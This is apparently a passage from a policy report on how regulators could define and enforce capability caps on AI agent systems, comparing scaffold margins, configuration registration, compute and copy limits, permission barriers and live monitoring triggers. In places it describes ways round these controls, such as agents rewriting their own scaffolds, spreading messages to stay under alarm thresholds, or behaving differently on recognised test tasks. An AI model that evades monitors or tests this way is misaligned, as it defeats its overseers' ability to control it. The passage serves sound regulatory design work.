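Under the first definition, a developer may release a model only if, with the best known scaffolds, it stays below the cap by a margin that allows for better ones later. The inspector still tests a model, but measures its scores with several scaffolds and tools to account for the systems people will build from it.

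Testing a model with one scaffold is not enough, even if that scaffold is the best on average. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software faults, all using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The five scaffolds had 52 solved faults in common. The best scaffold missed 37 faults that at least one other scaffold solved, and the other four each missed between 65 and 82 such faults. Some of this variation would also appear if one scaffold made five attempts, because a model's answers differ from run to run. Whatever the cause, an examiner who relied on a single run of the best scaffold would underestimate what the model can do.

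The score also depends on how much computing the examiner allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of leading models with different token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on narrow cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended this success rate to tasks that take about 14 hours. Another exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

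A score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out is only a lower bound on what a system can do, and an inspector enforcing a cap needs an upper bound. AISI is trying to find budgets beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. Such budgets exist for some subjects. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, probably because the models had no way to check their own answers. Where models can run code or test an attack, scores may keep rising at every affordable budget. A cap of this kind therefore has to state the computing budget at which it applies.

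Then the regulator has to choose the margin. METR (2024) suggested a margin to cover improvements by the developer before the next test and improvements by outsiders, particularly if they steal the model's weights. Developers have been vague about the margin's size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 25% for how it accounts for later improvements. The policy mentions a "safety buffer", but the evaluation recommends more detail about the improvements and forecasts behind it.

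Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast such a margin would run out. They published the paper in March 2024 for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks. They sorted techniques published between 2020 and 2023 into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and training data. They then estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain on an "average task", often by adjusting a benchmark result by hand.

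They then estimated how well the groups combine. Their formula counts the largest gain in full, raises the second-largest to the power *M*, the third to *M*², and so on. If *M* is 1, all the gains multiply in full, and if *M* is 0, only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by judgement and found that the gains together grew about tenfold a year. The table shows the results for other values they considered defensible. The last two columns follow from their formula and figures.

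| *M* | Growth in gains per year | Total gain by late 2023 | Time until a 20-fold margin runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold | about 1,200 | 26 months |
| 0.45 | 6-fold | about 5,700 | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 10-fold | about 45,000 | 16 months |
| 0.8 | 40-fold | about 2.4 million | 10 months |

There was almost no evidence for choosing between these values. Lifland and colleagues had expected two scaffolds, LATS and ReAct, to overlap heavily. But on HotpotQA, the two together raised performance by slightly more than the product of their separate gains, which would suggest a value close to 1. This was only one data point, and scaffolds may help unusually much on that test.

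Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Researchers tend to publish results on the tasks where their method works best, and newer methods often use more computing at run time, so the trend may be too steep. The data also leave out improvements that could not be found or measured, which may make the estimate too low. Returns must eventually diminish, since no scaffold would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. The five groups include retraining, so scaffolds alone would produce smaller gains.

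Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and they recommend new experiments that measure performance directly. Their forecast is too uncertain to use for setting a margin, but it shows that a fixed margin could become too small in less than a year.

A regulator could retest as scaffolds improve, so that the margin has to cover a shorter period. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends both retesting and forecasting, because a developer can't anticipate everything the research community might build. Retesting helps only if someone can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights.

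### Register the configuration

A regulator could approve one system at a time. The developer would register the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and maximum number of copies. The regulator would test that system, and any change to a registered item would require another test. The regulator would not have to guess what others might build or leave a margin for better scaffolds, because a system with a new scaffold would need its own approval.

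An inspector could read much of the configuration from existing software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how current agent products set limits on tools, files and networks. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps lists of allowed and forbidden tools for each agent, and GitHub's Copilot has similar settings on the command line. The test results could go in a scorecard like the one Gringras proposes, with a row for each configuration. The scorecard would also show how many answers, on average, a scaffold gives for each extra unsafe answer it causes.

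It is harder to prove that the registered system is the one running. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at run time. One is to run the model in a protected part of a chip that certifies which code is running there. Cloud companies already sell such hardware, but none of the four providers Ansari examined offers the certificate with ordinary model calls. He estimates that making it available would take two to three years.

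Frequent changes are the main weakness of registration. If small changes are exempt, they can add up. Under a 2% exemption, fifty changes that each raise performance by 1.9% would all pass, but together they would raise it 2.6-fold. Comparing the system with the last version tested, instead of the previous day's version, would prevent this. But the company would have to measure the effect of every change, which is most of the work of a retest.

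Some systems also change themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that a coding agent's improvements must shrink as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. They suspect that the agent can enlarge this set by rewriting its scaffold. For example, it might write and keep a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. An auditor who checked only whether the model had changed would miss this.

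Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would keep the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time. They also assume that every model has a limit that no scaffold can overcome. That limit is little help to a regulator, who doesn't know whether it lies below the cap.

Registration could cover scripts the system writes for itself, but if 1,000 copies each save one new script a day, a strict rule would require 1,000 retests a day. A regulator could instead require the system to delete these scripts after each task. The system would then stay close to the version that passed the test, but it would have to solve the same problems again whenever they came up.

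### Limit computing or copies

A regulator could limit the computing power a system uses, or the number of model copies under one orchestrator, instead of testing the system's abilities. An inspector would then only have to measure usage or count copies. All four providers in Ansari's survey already count the tokens in each request for billing and limit how quickly each customer can make requests.

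A regulator could also require limits built into the chips. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster. Other chips would stop running a model after a set amount of computation until an authority renewed permission.

AISI's results show that it is hard to find a model's upper limit by testing, but they also suggest that limiting computing would partly work. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task would therefore have restricted the best models to much shorter cybersecurity tasks than a limit of 50 million. The regulator would have to lower the limit over time, since newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

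The limit has to apply to each task, because an average can hide very heavy computing on a few of them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could use 100,000 times the usual amount of computing on a few important tasks. If one task in a million gets that much, the average rises by only 10%. It adds that a model close to human-expert level might make good use of so much computing, even though an older model might not.

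It isn't clear, though, where one task ends. Osogami notes that an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another. A developer could split a task of 50 million tokens into 20 tasks of 2.5 million, with each run starting from the notes of the one before. Osogami also points out that several organisations can run the same agent on one problem, perhaps without knowing about one another. Each could stay within its limit, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of organisations.

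A limit on copies has the same weakness. If the limit is 500 copies per orchestrator, a company can run two orchestrators with 500 each and have them exchange results through a shared file. To prevent this, the inspector has to find out whether the two groups are working together. That requires knowing what the computing is for, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) identifies as more intrusive than checking whether a large training run is happening.

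All such meters depend on the company that runs the hardware. Ansari found that 15 of his 20 mechanisms already have a basis in commercial technology, but he considered them ready only against cooperative operators and users of limited skill. He judged none adequate against a government that has advanced capabilities and runs its own systems.

### Limit permissions and messages

A fourth kind of rule restricts what agents can access and whom they can contact, but not how many there are or how skilled they are. Tomašev and colleagues describe such a scheme for agents that trade services in a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity that it can't forge, linked to a legal owner. It would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and data it can use.

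The market would also be divided into sub-markets with barriers between them. An agent that runs code could call one that retrieves data only through a slow, monitored gateway, where inspectors can read the messages. With 1,000 agents in ten groups of 100, only about a tenth of all pairs could communicate directly. To check the barriers, an inspector could compare each agent's permissions with its role and then try to make forbidden calls.

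Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If long experience shows that sequences of a certain length carry very little risk, a regulator could allow sequences one step longer. This avoids the difficult task of measuring the agent's effect on the world, since its actions are easier to record. But the limit depends on how an action is defined. If running a program counts as one action, an agent can write a program that does a million things and run it in a single step.

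Agents can also get around barriers through anything they share, such as a database or a folder of files. And every barrier makes the system less useful, since the system's value comes from acting on the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve outputs before they affect real systems, but accept that large volumes could overwhelm the reviewers. If 1,000 agents each make one request an hour and each review takes two minutes, about 33 people must be reviewing at all times.

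A system's permissions are also a poor measure of its ability. The pipeline that solved five of the six olympiad problems had no tools and no outside connection, so limits on permissions would barely have affected it. These limits can restrict what a system does, but a regulator who wants to prevent superhuman discoveries needs another rule.

### Trigger on live behaviour

Inspectors could also watch the running system and intervene when its behaviour changes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest software that responds when one group of agents uses an unusual share of the computing power, an agent creates new agents too quickly, or success on test tasks suddenly jumps. The software would isolate the agents involved and restrict their resources. In an emergency, it could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves, or pause all non-essential activity.

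The response would have to be automatic. If the number of agents doubles every ten minutes, ten become 1,000 in a little over an hour, so an inspector who took an hour to react would act too late.

A further control is to monitor for emerging clusters of capability, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". Software would map which agents exchange messages and look for small groups that keep exchanging a lot of information. Suppose 12 agents from four firms exchange half the messages in a network of 1,000 agents for several weeks and begin to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. No firm would see the whole pattern in its own records, but the operator of the market could. The method still needs work because existing software for finding groups is designed for human social networks, where members don't copy themselves, disappear and return under another name, or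 act through newly created agents.

Capable agents might also learn to stay just below a threshold, for example by spreading their messages over time so that no burst sets off an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing thresholds that agents can't see. But a company can't be sure of obeying a limit it isn't allowed to know. It would be fairer to publish the cap, keep only the alarm thresholds secret, and treat an alarm as a reason to inspect rather than proof of a breach.

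False alarms could still overwhelm the inspectors. If software checks 1,000 deployments every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, it produces 24 false alarms a day. Gradual growth could also go unnoticed, because a system that improves by 2% a day doubles its performance in 35 days without a sudden jump. The success trigger also requires inspectors to slip test tasks into the system's ordinary work, and an agent that recognises the tests may behave differently.

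These controls are mostly proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues describe many of them as not yet fully developed. The scheme also assumes that agents trade inside a market whose operator can see every transaction, but agents on the open internet have no such operator.

### One deployment under all five definitions

Suppose a biotechnology company uses a capped model to design proteins. Each copy of its system has an orchestrator, three sub-agents, web search and a tool that predicts protein structures. The company runs 1,000 copies, which share their results. Human experts with the same tools solve 50% of a set of hard design problems in a day, and the cap forbids any system that solves more. The bare model solves 10% and one copy of the system solves 40%, but all 1,000 copies together solve 80%, which is well over the cap.

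| Definition | Over the cap? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Best known scaffold plus a margin | Uncertain | The forecast of future gains |
| Registered configuration | Yes | A test of all 1,000 copies together |
| Computing limit of 10²⁰ operations per second | No | The system uses 0.4% of the limit |
| Limit of 500 copies per orchestrating system | Yes | Whether inspectors treat the copies as one group |
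| Permissions and communication | No | The agents can't order materials or run experiments |
| Live triggers | Only if the system grew quickly | The rate of new agents and the jump in success |

The first result depends on which rate in the SaferAI forecast the examiners use. Suppose they test one copy, measure 40%, and add a one-year margin, and that tenfold more training compute adds 15 points on this test. At the forecast's slowest rate, the margin is 9 points and the model passes with 49%. At the central rate it fails with 55%, and at the fastest it fails with 64%. A failure would apply to everyone who uses the model, including a company that runs a single copy without the protein tool.

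Registration leads to the right decision only if the inspector tests the system at full size. An inspector who tested only one copy would approve the system at 40%. If the company registered ten copies and later expanded to 1,000, it would need a new test. That test would require as much computing power as the deployment itself, and problems whose answers the agents can't find on the web.

The figure for computing is based on an assumed 10¹⁴ operations per second for each of the 4,000 agents, as in the earlier examples. Together they use 4 × 10¹⁷, so the proposed limit on computing would allow 250 such deployments to operate as one system. This deployment exceeds the limit on copies, but the company could divide it into two groups of 500 and claim that they work separately.

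The permission rule does not apply, because the agents only read pages, use the protein tool and write designs. It would apply if the company let them order DNA from a supplier without a person's approval. The live triggers may also not go off if the company starts all 1,000 copies on the first day, because the software has no earlier, smaller system to compare them with. The same system sets off the alarm if the company expands from ten copies to 1,000 in an afternoon.

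A regulator could make registration the legal definition and use the other measures to check that a system still matches it. Token counts would show whether the company was running more copies than it had declared, and gateway records would show whether two supposedly separate groups were exchanging results. This would work for large deployments in commercial data centres, but not for open-weight models on private computers.
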